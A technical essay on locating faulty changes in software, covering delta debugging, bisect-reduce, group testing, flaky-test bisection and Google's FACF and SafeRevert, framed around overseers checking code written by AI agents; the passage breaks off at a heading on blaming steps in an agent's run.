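TRIM and delta debugging removed about the same amount, but delta debugging's slowest search took much longer. Each kernel test takes about half an hour, and the slowest search took at most 8 hours with TRIM and more than 21 with delta debugging. Asking a language model to shrink the patches worked less well. Even with the best of three prompts, Gemini 3 Flash removed only 10.5 to 13.4 percent. Depending on the prompt and the agent, between 3.8 and 44.9 percent of its attempts were unusable, for instance because the bug came back or the patch got longer.

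TRIM can remove something necessary if no test covers it. To measure this, Mathai and colleagues also trimmed repairs of Python projects and checked them against tests that TRIM hadn't used. Of 330 working repairs, 327 still passed, and 18 had become identical to the human developer's fix. The other three had lost a necessary edit. For the kernel bugs, a language model judged whether each patch was equivalent to the human one. After trimming, the success rate fell by about one percentage point for one agent and changed little or rose for the others.

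Trimming leaves an overseer with less code that could contain a fault. The record of the agent's work could also help find the cause of a failure. Edits from the same round often depend on each other, so keeping them together should produce fewer hybrids that don't build, as grouping by function did for GDB.

### When the failing set is not what needs repair

A minimal failing set can contain parts with nothing wrong in them. Tao and Xue illustrate ddmin with an eight-line program that should count to seven but prints "Line 10" at the end. ddmin reduces it to the faulty line and the opening line, which the program needs to compile. Parts 5 and 7 in the earlier example also had nothing wrong in them, and stayed only because removing either one broke the build.

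Even when parts do cause the failure, testing combinations of old and new versions cannot show which one to repair. Cleve and Zeller call something a cause if the failure would not have happened without it, and point out that only a test can prove this. By that definition, the new file 12 and the new file 417 both cause the crash on empty lists. A developer can stop the crash by making file 12 reject empty lists again or by making file 417 stop sending them. The right repair depends on what the two files were supposed to do.

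Sometimes the right repair lies outside the suspect parts. The change that Zeller's search found in GDB only corrected the wording of a message. DDD, a graphical program that controls GDB and reads its replies, relied on the old wording and could not interpret the new one. Undoing the change made the two programs work together again, but the lasting repair was to DDD, which was not among the 8,721 suspects.

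## Faults that combine, hide or cancel one another

In the empty-list example, the new files 12 and 417 fail only together. Two files can also affect each other's faults in other ways, and the table shows the test results for four of these ways.

| Suspect files in the hybrid | Both needed | A hides a second fault | A cancels B | A and B cancel each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | pass | pass | pass | pass |
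| A only | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| B only | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| A and B | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The empty-list pair belongs in the "both needed" column. One fault can also hide another. Suppose the new file A crashes at start-up, before it can send the empty lists that the new file B can't handle. The results are the same as if the crash were the only fault, so no choice of hybrids can reveal the problem with the lists. *Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) leaves such cases out of its analysis for this reason. The overseer can discover the second fault only after repairing the crash.

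Faults can cancel one another when the new file B crashes on some inputs but the new file A catches the crash and returns a default value. They also cancel when one file doubles a price and another halves it. In both cases the whole system passes its tests, so the overseer has no failure to investigate until somebody replaces one of the files.

Whether two files interact also depends on the reference version. The new file 417 sends empty lists, a fault that the old file 12 cancels by rejecting them. If the reference version's file 12 accepted empty lists, the new file 417 would break the system by itself, and an ordinary search would find it.

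### Why halving loses a pair

When one half of the suspect files passes, binary splitting moves on to the other half. With an interacting pair, there are three possibilities:

| Where the two files are | Left half suspect | Right half suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the left half | fail | pass |
| Both in the right half | pass | fail |
| One in each half | pass | pass |

When the left half passes, an interacting pair of files may be in the right half or split between the two. If it is split, the search discards one of the files with the left half, and every later test passes. With 1,000 files, the first cut splits a random pair just over half the time, and a later cut must split any pair that survives, because halving continues until one file is left. Halving alone therefore never isolates an interacting pair, although a final check like FLiT's will show that the answer is wrong.

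### Bisect-reduce

Cox, Keith Randall and David Chase of the Go project spent about a decade developing a search that avoids this. Cox explains it on research!rsc with a program of ten functions: add, cos, div, exp, mod, mul, sin, sqr, sub and tan. The program fails when the compiler optimizes all ten and passes when it optimizes none. The optimized functions are the suspect parts, and the unoptimized ones are the reference version. The program fails only when cos and sin are both optimized.

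The simplest method looks for the shortest list of functions, counting from the top, that makes the test fail when optimized. The test passes with the first five functions optimized, fails with the first seven and passes with the first six. The seventh function, sin, is therefore necessary, and the three after it are not. The search then keeps sin optimized and repeats the process on the six functions before it. The test fails with sin and the first three optimized, passes with sin and the first one, and fails with sin and the first two, so the second function, cos, is also necessary. A seventh test, with only cos and sin optimized, fails and rules out the first function, add.

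Cox calls the more general method *bisect-reduce*. Like Junker's QuickXplain, it reduces one half of the list at a time, while *forced* functions stay optimized in every test. It forces the whole second half while reducing the first, then forces only what remains of the first half while reducing the second.

| Test | Optimized functions | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mul, sin, sqr, sub, tan | pass | The first half contains a necessary function |
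| 2 | div, exp, mod and the second half | pass | add or cos is necessary |
| 3 | cos, div, exp, mod and the second half | fail | Drop add, keep cos |
| 4 | cos and the second half | fail | Drop div, exp and mod |
| 5 | cos | pass | The second half contains a necessary function |
| 6 | cos, sqr, sub, tan | pass | mul or sin is necessary |
| 7 | cos, sin, sqr, sub, tan | fail | Drop mul, keep sin |
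| 8 | cos, sin | fail | Drop sqr, sub and tan |

Forcing ensures that the tests can still trigger the failure. In tests 1 to 4, sin is always optimized, so the result depends only on cos. In tests 5 to 8, cos is always optimized, so the result depends only on sin.

Most failures have a single culprit, so Cox prefers a version that first tests each half by itself and forces functions only if neither half fails. If add also broke the program alone, this version would find it, while the search in the table would still end with cos and sin. This version can still miss a single culprit, although Cox describes it as guaranteed to find one when one exists. Suppose add and cos fail only together and tan fails alone. The first half fails because it contains add and cos, so the search narrows that half down to the pair and never reaches tan in the second half.

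Zeller's 1999 algorithm was meant to work the same way, but Cox found a mistake in it. While reducing the second half, the algorithm forces the *whole* first half instead of what remains of it. Suppose cos fails with tan, and exp fails with sin. With the second half forced, the search reduces the first half to cos. It should then force only cos and find tan. Zeller's version also forces exp, so it can stop at sin and report cos and sin, which pass together. Simple test cases don't expose the mistake because they never reach the step that forces functions. Testing the reported set once more would expose it.

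### Choosing code by hash

A large program has too many functions to list in every command. The developers of HotSpot, a compiler for Java, numbered the functions instead, but the numbers can change from run to run if the compiler works on several functions at once. Go's *bisect* tool uses a *hash*, a fixed calculation that turns a file name and line number into a random-looking 64-bit number. The tool selects a set of code locations by the last binary digits of their hashes. About half of all hashes end in 0, about a quarter end in 10, and each further digit halves the set.

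Go (2023) documents the tool's patterns. For example, 01+10-1001 selects the locations whose hash ends in 01 or 10, except those ending in 1001. An exclamation mark in front of a pattern switches the selected changes off instead of on, which helps when a program passes with all the changes and fails without them.

A hash can also identify a *call stack*, the chain of function calls that led to a piece of code. The same library function can then run its new version for one caller and its old version for another. Both versions stay in the program, so the overseer can test any combination without building a new hybrid. Agents rewriting a library could keep the old code behind such a switch until the new code has been shown to work.

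The Go developers began in 2015 with a new back end, the part of the compiler that produces machine code. Randall's first tool chose which functions the new back end compiled and assumed that a single function was responsible for the failure. Chase's successor to that tool also looked for only one such function, and it remained in use for many years.

When the Go team changed how loops work, a few test failures depended on a pair of loops. In older versions of Go, all passes through a loop shared one loop variable, while the new version gives each pass its own. This corrected many programs but broke some tests that had relied on the old behaviour by accident. In most cases, bisect could identify a single loop as the cause. In a few, changing any single loop did no harm, but changing a specific pair made the test fail.

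Code outside the search can also contribute to a failure. After the change to Go's timers, Cox spent half an hour on a failing test whose only timer ran for a minute, which the change shouldn't have affected. The call stack that bisect reported showed that a separate testing layer was shortening the minute to a nanosecond. The new timers go off promptly even at such short settings, and this made the test fail. The testing layer hadn't changed, so no search over the new code could have identified it, but it was visible in the call stack.

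### The cost of finding one combination

Suppose a failure occurs only when t particular files are present together. A random half of all the files contains all t with probability 2^−t, which is 25 percent for two files, 3 percent for five and 0.1 percent for ten. An overseer who chose hybrids at random would need a great many tests to find a failing one when t is large.

Starting from a known failure is much cheaper. Angluin and Chen analyse a general form of the repeated search that finds sin and then cos. It maintains a failing set and a group of candidates within it, such that removing the whole group makes the failure disappear. The group must therefore contain a necessary file. The search removes half of the group and tests the rest of the set. If the failure persists, it discards that half and continues with the other. If the failure disappears, it puts the half back and continues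 there. Each necessary file takes at most about log₂ n tests, so the whole set takes about

t log₂ n,

plus one test after each find to check whether the set is complete. For 1,000 files, that is at most 22 tests for a pair and 55 for a set of five, close to the counting bounds of 19 and 43. Bisect-reduce, like QuickXplain, may need about 40 tests for a pair.

The overseer can also run many of the tests at once by giving the items binary numbers and splitting them by digit, as Angluin and Chen do. To find one interacting pair among 1,000 files, a simple version gives each file its own ten-digit binary number. For each digit position, the overseer tests two hybrids, one whose suspect files are those with a 0 there and one whose suspect files are those with a 1. If either hybrid fails, both members of the pair have that hybrid's digit in that position, and if both pass, the two members differ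 there.

These 20 tests don't show which member has which digit in the positions where the two differ. A second round can determine this by comparing the first such position with each of the others. Each comparison tests a hybrid of all the files that have the same digit in both positions. If the hybrid fails, each member has matching digits there, and if it passes, each has opposite digits. This takes at most nine more tests, so two rounds and 29 tests identify the pair. An overseer who wants a single round can compare all 45 pairs of positions from the start, for a total of 65 tests. Both designs assume that there is only one interacting pair and no other fault.

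A search becomes less useful as the number of files that must combine to cause a failure grows. Suppose each of the 1,000 new files delays start-up by one millisecond, and the test fails if the total delay reaches 1,000 milliseconds. The test fails only when all 1,000 files are present, and restoring any one of them makes it pass. Every file therefore counts as a cause, and the search correctly returns all 1,000 as the minimal failing set, which doesn't narrow anything down.

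If the limit were 600 milliseconds, any 600 files would form a minimal failing set, and the order of the search would determine which ones it reported. *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023) mentions a model for such cases, *threshold group testing*, in which a test is positive once it includes enough defective items. For a slow start-up, measuring each file's delay would be simpler than searching with a pass/fail test.

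### Finding every combination

Finding all the failing sets is much harder than finding one. Mathematicians describe this problem with a *hypergraph*, which consists of points and sets of points called edges. Here the points are files and the edges are minimal failing sets. A test shows whether the suspect files include at least one complete edge. Researchers in molecular biology arrived at the same model, which *Concomitant Group Testing* calls *complex group testing*. Similarly, a chemical mixture reacts if it contains all the ingredients of at least one reaction.

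Small failing sets can hide a larger one. Suppose 50 new files form five groups of ten, and any two new files from the same group clash. A set of five new files, one from each group, also fails together. A hybrid with two new files from the same group fails because of the clash, so it gives no information about the set of five. A useful hybrid can therefore contain only one new file from each group, so it checks only one of the 100,000 possible sets. Finding the right set could take nearly 100,000 tests.

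This arrangement explains a general lower bound that Angluin and Chen cite from their earlier work. With m failing sets of up to r files each, the worst case takes at least on the order of

(2m/r)^(r/2)

tests. An overseer who repairs faults along the way can avoid this cost. Once the clashes are gone, the set of five causes a failure of its own, and a search starting from that failure finds it in a few dozen tests.

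Finding all the failing sets also takes fewer tests if the sets are the same size. For pairs, Angluin and Chen's earlier method takes on the order of log n tests per pair. For sets of r files, the number of tests their 2006 method takes is proportional to the number of sets, but it includes a factor of 2^(4r), which is about a million for r = 5.

*Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) gives a method for finding sets of different sizes with on the order of n log⁵ n tests, provided no file belongs to more than one set. That is far fewer than the 2^n tests needed to try every hybrid, but for 1,000 files it is still about 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

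Choosing all the tests in advance increases the number needed. According to *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025), finding m arbitrary pairs this way takes at least on the order of m² log n tests, or n² if that is smaller. Earlier researchers had found designs that need fewer tests when the pairs occur at random, and the paper extends these designs to larger random sets. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) adapts binary splitting to sets of three. These reductions in testing may not carry over to code, because files that share an interface are more likely to interact than files chosen at random.

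### Combinations of old and new

A hypergraph can describe "new file A fails with new file B" but not "new file A fails with *old* file C". To cover both, testers treat each file as a setting with two values, old and new. A *covering array* is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings occurs at least once. (There are also arrays for three or more settings.) Four tests are enough for three files:

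| Test | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

If one combination of two versions causes a failure, at least one of these tests will fail, but the result may not show which combination is at fault. If only test 4 fails, the cause could be new A with new B, new A with old C, or new B with old C. A test with all three files new will then fail only if the cause is new A with new B. If it passes, a test with only A new will distinguish the other two.

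Charles Colbourn and Daniel McClary proposed *locating arrays*, which include enough tests from the start to identify the faulty combination. According to *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021), they designed several types, each for a given number of faulty combinations of a given size. In a locating array, every possible set of faulty combinations produces a different pattern of passes and failures. Constrained arrays extend the original design to systems where some combinations of settings are impossible, such as hybrids that don't build.

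### When one part cancels another

Cancellation makes a failure non-monotone, meaning that adding a file to a failing set can make it pass. A search for one failing set can then return too many files. Suppose the new file A calculates wrong totals, the new file B replaces implausible totals with earlier ones, and the new file C switches B's check off. The complete system fails, but A and B pass without C. If the search tests A and B first, it therefore treats C as necessary. It then tests C alone, which passes, and A with C, which fails, so it reports both A and C even though A would have failed alone.

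Trying to remove each reported file once more, as ddmin does, would expose the error. Skipping that step could lead to a bad repair, such as reverting C. The complete system would then pass because B's check works again, but A would still calculate wrong totals.

Group testing also models cancellation, using *inhibitors*, which are healthy items that make a test negative even if it includes defective items. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) gives the example of a substance that stops a chemical reaction. For a set S of suspect files, f(S) = 1 if S contains at least one faulty file and no inhibitor. A system that contains an inhibitor therefore always passes when tested as a whole, so this model describes a fault that nobody has noticed yet, not one behind a known failure.

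Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors*, work out how many tests it takes to find d defective items among n when there are also r inhibitors. If r is at most a fixed multiple of d, on the order of d log n tests are enough, as in ordinary group testing. If r is much larger than d, their method takes on the order of (r²/d) log n tests.

The number rises because a hybrid can fail only if it contains no inhibitors. With one faulty file and ten inhibitors, the best random hybrid includes each suspect file with probability 1/11, and it fails only about once in 29 tests. Without inhibitors, the overseer could make half of the hybrids fail and learn much more from each result.

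Real inhibitors may cancel some faults but not others. For example, a file that catches crashes does nothing about wrong totals. *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (2015) allows for this by letting each inhibitor cancel its own set of defective items. This model fits a system that fails as a whole, because there can be faults that no inhibitor cancels. An overseer who repairs those faults may end up with a system that passes but still contains the cancelled ones.

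### How often faults interact

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the best-known figures on how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies.

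Most failures needed one condition, and none needed more than six. In an earlier study of recalled medical devices, 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Only three of those failures needed more than two, and the most complex needed four. In another study, of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70 percent of failures needed only one or two conditions.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page from the US standards agency NIST, calls this pattern the *interaction rule* and recommends testing all combinations of up to four to six settings. For a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs, compared with 10^20 tests to cover every combination of all 20.

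These studies counted conditions in the input and settings, not faulty parts of the code. A single bad line can cause a failure only when two conditions are met, while two files that use different orders for day and month may fail on every input. The figures therefore indicate how specific a test has to be to trigger a fault, but not how often two files together cause a failure.

The evidence on how often a single part of the code causes a failure is mostly anecdotal. Bentley and colleagues say that single culprits are frequent, and Cox considers them the usual case but needed to search for pairs in practice. In the C compiler that Claude agents wrote, some pairs of files failed only together, but Carlini doesn't say how many. Go's earlier tools couldn't identify pairs, so their long use shows that single culprits are common enough for such tools to be useful, but not how rare pairs are.

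The overseer doesn't need to know how often faults combine before choosing a method. Cox's preferred version first tests each half alone, so finding a single culprit among 1,000 files takes at most about 20 tests. It runs the extra tests needed to find a combination only when both halves pass.

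## Tests that give unreliable answers

All the searches so far treat a single test result as certain, but a flaky test can be wrong in two ways. A *false failure* happens when a healthy version fails by chance, perhaps because another program has used up the machine's memory. A *false pass* happens when a faulty version passes because that run didn't trigger the fault, which is common when a crash depends on the timing of two operations.

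The overseer can rarely tell from a test's code how often the test will give a wrong result. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) examines three programs that predict flakiness from test code. It concludes that the code often lacks the necessary information and that shortcuts in popular benchmarks had inflated the programs' scores. The overseer has to run the test many times to learn its error rates.

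### How one wrong result leads to an innocent commit

If commit 700 of 1,000 broke the system but version 500 fails by chance, bisection moves to the first 500 commits, where every later test passes, and wrongly identifies commit 500. If commit 300 broke the system but version 500 passes by chance, the search moves to the last 500 commits, where every later test fails, and wrongly identifies commit 501. In both cases, the wrong result came from either the last passing version or the first failing one, so rerunning the test on those two versions checks the answer with only two more runs.

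If healthy versions fail 20 percent of the time and faulty ones always fail, a ten-test bisection finds the faulty change only about 35 percent of the time. A tool can at least detect unreliable tests by repeating each one and comparing the results, as Go's bisect does.

Recovering from an error can take a long time. In *bayesian bisection* (2024), a programmer describes a test that failed so rarely that a ten-step search would have taken about four days. If the last "good" commit then turned out to be bad, every commit that had seemed good would be suspect again, and the programmer would have had to search that smaller range from the start.

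### What repetition costs

The simplest remedy is to run each test several times. If tests can fail falsely but never pass falsely, a single pass proves that a version is healthy, so the overseer reruns a failing version until it passes or has failed a set number of times. With a 20 percent false-failure rate, a healthy version fails six times in a row with probability 0.2^6, or about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 3,125 for five runs. With a limit of six, a healthy version needs 1.25 runs on average to pass, while a faulty one takes all six. A ten-step bisection with about five versions of each kind therefore takes about 36 runs.

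If only false passes occur, the rule is reversed, and a single failure proves that a version is faulty. Suppose a fault fires once in 1,000 runs, and the overseer is testing a hybrid that contains half of the suspect files. If the fault is in that half, the hybrid still passes m runs in a row with probability 0.999^m. This drops to 1 percent at

m = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,600.

The overseer therefore needs about 4,600 clean runs to conclude with 99 percent confidence that one half is free of the fault. A half that contains the fault takes about 1,000 runs to fail. Ten halvings take about 28,000 runs, or 19 days on one machine at a minute per run, and still leave about a 5 percent chance that at least one answer is wrong.

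To choose m, the number of clean runs to require, the overseer has to know how often the fault makes the test fail. In a 2025 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer recommends first running the test five to ten times on the version where the failure appeared. If it fails a quarter of the time, 17 clean runs are enough for 99 percent confidence that a version doesn't have the fault. But five to ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Two failures in eight runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, which would require about 140 clean runs.

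V8's *Flake bisect* automates this procedure for the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It runs the test repeatedly on the failing version, doubling the number of repetitions until one batch contains enough failures, for example four. It then tries progressively older versions until it finds one with no failures, and bisects between the two, counting a version as bad if its batch has at least one failure. A faulty version that averages four failures per batch has about a 2 percent chance of passing a whole batch. The real risk may be higher, because stopping once four failures appear tends to overstate the failure rate. V8 recommends repeating the search with more repetitions when confidence is low. The method fails for faults that occur once in a million runs or only when other tests are running on the same machine.

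Syzbot, the kernel-testing system whose bisections were often wrong, now estimates the error accumulated over a search and applies a threshold to the result, according to *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (2023). This should reduce the number of wrong answers, but it doesn't find more culprit commits.

Neither rule works when both kinds of error occur. For example, if a test fails 1 percent of the time on healthy versions and 3 percent of the time on faulty ones, a single pass or failure doesn't prove whether a version is faulty, so the overseer has to compare failure rates.

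### Updating a probability for every version

*Noisy binary search* gives every version a probability of being the culprit and updates all the probabilities after each run, instead of discarding half of the versions. Following Bayes' rule, it multiplies each version's probability by the chance of seeing the result if that version were the culprit, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In an example with five versions, each is equally likely to be the one that introduced the fault. The test always fails on faulty versions and fails 20 percent of the time on healthy ones. Version 3 fails. If the fault began in version 1, 2 or 3, version 3 is faulty and was certain to fail. If it began in version 4 or 5, version 3 is healthy and had a 20 percent chance of failing. The first three probabilities therefore stay at 0.2 and the other two drop to 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.68,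 gives 29.4 percent for each of the first three versions and 5.9 percent for each of the others.

The search next tests the first version at which the running total of the probabilities reaches one half, which here is version 2. The table shows the rest of the search, assuming that version 4 is the real culprit and the first failure was therefore false.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
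|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Version 3 fails | 29.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Version 2 passes | 0 | 0 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Version 3 passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Version 4 fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Version 4 fails again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.2% | 3.8% |

Ordinary bisection would have permanently excluded version 4 after the first failure. This search automatically returned to version 3 because most of the probability was there.

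The method comes from communication theory. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes the version that Horstein published in 1963. A sender wants to send a number over a line that sometimes flips a bit, and can see which bits arrive. At each step, the sender transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current probability distribution. In debugging, the number is the position of the faulty part, and the test is the unreliable line.

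Burnashev and Zigangirov worked out in 1974 how many tests the search needs when the tests have a fixed error rate. Ben-Or and Hassidim rediscovered essentially the same algorithm in 2008 and presented it as Bayesian inference. In between, Karp and Kleinberg studied a harder problem in which each version has its own unknown failure rate and the rates never fall from one version to the next. The search has to find where the rates cross a given level. This model would suit a system that becomes less reliable over several commits.

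Karp and Kleinberg proved that their algorithms need at most a constant multiple of the fewest possible runs. But Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the constant is so large that simply repeating each test does better for any history of realistic length. Gretta and Price's algorithm uses most of its runs for Bayesian updates. In simulations with a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many runs as their algorithm.

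### The information in an unreliable test

A reliable test gives at most one bit of information per run, and an unreliable one gives less. Its *capacity* C is the most information that a run can provide on average. Finding one culprit among n versions takes about

log₂ n / C

runs. If the test is wrong with probability p on healthy and faulty versions alike, C = 1 − h(p), where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

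According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), this many runs are both necessary and sufficient for large n. Gretta and Price extended the result to tests whose two error rates differ. For 1,000 versions, the formula gives these figures:

| Faulty versions fail | Healthy versions fail | Bits per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | never | 1 | 10 |
| always | 20% of the time | 0.62 | 16 |
| 80% of the time | 20% of the time | 0.28 | 36 |
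| 3% of the time | 1% of the time | 0.0039 | 2,600 |
| 0.1% of the time | never | 0.00053 | 19,000 |

With 20 percent false failures, Bayesian updating needs about 16 runs, compared with 36 for repetition. For the fault that fires once in 1,000 runs, it needs 19,000 instead of 28,000. The savings are somewhat smaller in practice because the formula behind these figures leaves out the extra runs that raise confidence at the end. For the test that is wrong 20 percent of the time in both directions, a formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives about 11 extra runs to reach 99 percent confidence.

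When a fault causes a failure in only one of 1,000 runs, a run is most informative on a version with about a 37 percent chance of containing the fault, rather than on the median version, where the chance is about 50 percent.

The overseer may not know either error rate. *Git Bayesect* describes a tool for finding the commit that made a test suite fail more often, when nobody knows how much the failure rate has risen. The tool estimates the unknown rates from the same runs it uses to find the commit.

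Repeating tests can still be better when building a version takes much longer than testing it. Dorward, Johnston and colleagues (2021) point out in *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding* that the Bayesian search uses fewer test runs but spreads them over more commits, so it needs more builds.

These results also assume that errors are random and independent. They don't apply if an opponent chooses when the test gives a wrong answer.

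### Several faults and an unreliable test

Random errors affect group testing in a similar way. If each result is wrong with probability p, Aldridge and colleagues report that finding k faults among n files takes about

k log₂(n/k) / (1 − h(p))

tests, provided that faults are rare enough. This is the number for a reliable test divided by the capacity. An error rate of 11 percent halves the capacity, so it doubles the number of tests. For five faults among 1,000 files, the counting bound rises from 43 tests to about 86. No method can get below this limit, even if it chooses each test in light of earlier results.

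The decoder has to suit the kind of error. COMP clears every file that appears in a passing test. It still works if the only errors are false failures, because a pass still proves that the files in that test are healthy, but fewer tests pass. When the design assigns files to tests independently at random, a 20 percent false-failure rate raises the number of tests needed by a quarter.

False passes are more harmful than false failures, because a single false pass makes COMP clear a faulty file. Aldridge and colleagues describe a version that instead counts how many of a file's tests fail. If results are wrong 10 percent of the time and about half of all tests fail, a faulty file fails about 90 percent of its tests and a healthy one about 50 percent. A threshold between those rates can separate faulty files from healthy ones, but only if each file appears in enough tests. With five faults among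 1,000 files, putting each file in 60 of about 420 tests leaves a few percent risk of error. The earlier design, which assumed reliable tests, put each file in 17 of 120 tests.

The limit for this error rate is about 81 tests, so simple counting is wasteful. Better decoders also use information about which other files were in each failing test. One, belief propagation, repeatedly updates each file's probability of being faulty, using the test results and the current probabilities of the files tested with it. It works well in experiments, though Aldridge and colleagues know of no guarantee for it.

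A *dilution* model is more realistic than a fixed error rate for faults that cause failures only occasionally. If each fault causes a failure in half of all runs, independently of the others, a hybrid with one faulty file fails half the time and a hybrid with three fails seven times out of eight. False passes are therefore most common in hybrids with a single faulty file, which are the most useful for identifying that file.

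### Flake Aware Culprit Finding at Google

Google uses a noisy binary search called FACF to find the commits that break its tests. Its developers submit changes to one shared codebase with an unbranched history. They submit too many to run every test on every version, so Google runs tests periodically. When a test fails, any relevant change since it last passed may be responsible. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes the search.

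FACF assumes that a faulty version never passes, but that a healthy version may fail with probability f, estimated mainly from the test's past failure rate. A pass therefore eliminates every commit up to and including the tested version. After a failure, FACF multiplies the probability of each later commit by f and then rescales all the probabilities, as in the five-version example. If a fault makes the test fail only occasionally, the first assumption is wrong, and one false pass can permanently eliminate the real culprit.

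The search also allows for there being no culprit, because the original failure may have been false. Standard bisection can't return this result, since it always ends at some commit. Suppose we estimate from past results a 40 percent chance that there is no culprit, and f is 20 percent. If the latest version passes when FACF reruns the test, there is no culprit. If it fails again, the chance that there is no culprit drops to 12 percent.

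The other starting probabilities come from the *build graph*, which records which files each program or test depends on. FACF counts the steps in this graph between the files a commit changed and the failing test, and gives closer commits a higher probability. It then tests a version near the point that divides the total probability in half. If it hasn't yet tested the version just before the most likely culprit, it prefers that one, because a pass there would be conclusive.

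Unequal starting probabilities also help when the test is reliable. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes a bisection tool for large systems that uses an ordinary pass/fail test but splits the history so that each part is about equally likely to contain the bug, based on estimated probabilities, instead of splitting it at the middle commit. The paper reports that when the history is split at the middle commit, one half is often much more likely than the other to contain the bug.

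Henderson and colleagues compared ten versions of FACF and bisection on 13,600 test breakages. About 60 percent had a culprit, and the rest were false alarms. To establish the right answers, they reran the tests at least eight times for each check. They rejected a suspected culprit if the test ever passed on it or never passed on the version before it. They also ran the tests in different orders and repeated the check 17 hours later, in case the result depended on the time of day.

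When there was a real culprit, FACF found it about 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.1 percent for bisection with one run per version. For false alarms, FACF was more accurate by a much larger margin and used slightly fewer runs. Bisection with reruns can also recognize false alarms, but it has to do the reruns on every breakage because nobody knows beforehand which ones are false. The starting probabilities reduced the number of runs but did not, on their own, make FACF more accurate. Many searches needed only two builds.

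The comparison may favour FACF, because the verified culprits came from Google's production system, which already used FACF. If FACF consistently identified the wrong culprit for a breakage, that breakage was less likely to enter the data with the correct one.

The number of failing tests can also help distinguish real culprits from false alarms without further testing. An average of 224 tests failed when a range of commits contained a real culprit, compared with eight for a false alarm. Because each false alarm involved so few tests, false alarms made up two thirds of the distinct ranges but only 40 percent of the breakages.

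### When to revert a change automatically

Once a search has named a commit, a system could revert it automatically. In *SafeRevert*, Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues (2024) examine when the evidence is strong enough to do so. They measured FACF's accuracy at 99.54 percent per broken test, but only 77.37 percent of the changes it identified as culprits were at fault.

The two figures differ because a change that causes failures often breaks many tests, while a wrongly identified change is usually linked to only a few. Suppose FACF investigates 10,000 broken tests and gets 46 of them wrong. If the 9,954 correct results identify only 157 changes, and the 46 wrong results each identify a different change that broke nothing, then 46 of the 203 identified changes, or 23 percent, are wrong.

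FACF was also less accurate per test than its designers intended. They set it to stop at 99.99 percent certainty, but the calculation assumes that runs are independent. The time of day or a busy machine can make several runs fail together, so six failures in a row on an overloaded machine are much weaker evidence than the calculated probability of 0.2^6 implies. Spreading reruns over different machines and times helps reduce this problem.

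If Google had reverted every change that FACF blamed, it would have wrongly undone about 20 to 130 changes a day, out of 300 to 500. A developer whose change is wrongly reverted has to investigate another team's tests, which the change didn't break. Changes to core libraries are especially likely to be wrongly blamed because so many tests depend on those libraries, and some library teams had opted out of earlier automatic systems for this reason.

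Google's existing rule was to revert a change only if it was blamed for failures in at least ten tests. SafeRevert replaces this rule with a machine-learning model that also uses how flaky those tests have been, how large the change is and how many other changes were suspected. The team allowed at most 1 percent of reverts to be wrong. They trained and tuned the model on about three months of data, then compared it with the old rule on the following two weeks.

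| | Ten-test rule | SafeRevert |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty changes reverted | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| Correct reverts | 860 | 1,823 |
| Share of reverts that were wrong | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong reverts per day | 0.86 | 0.6 |

The tests' history of flakiness was the most useful information to add to the number of tests implicating a change. Henderson and colleagues caution that their records may include information that a live system wouldn't have had in time. Even with that possible advantage, SafeRevert left 44 percent of the faulty changes for people to handle, because the evidence against them was too weak to revert them within the limit on wrong reverts.

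## Replaying an agent's run to find the step that caused the failure

An agent's run can fail as a whole, just as a codebase can, and the parts to test are the steps of the run. Suppose an agent that answers complaints for an online shop spends 60 steps on one complaint, reading policies, looking up orders and issuing refunds, and the customer ends up with the wrong amount. To test a step, the overseer restores everything to its state just before that step, corrects the agent's action or leaves it alone, lets the agent continue, and checks the final amount.

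Steps are harder to swap than files. If the overseer changes step 5, the agent sees something different at step 6, so the rest of the recorded run no longer applies and the agent has to produce new steps. Every test therefore uses recorded steps up to the change and new steps after it, and like other tests of agents, it can be flaky.

### Two definitions of the step to blame

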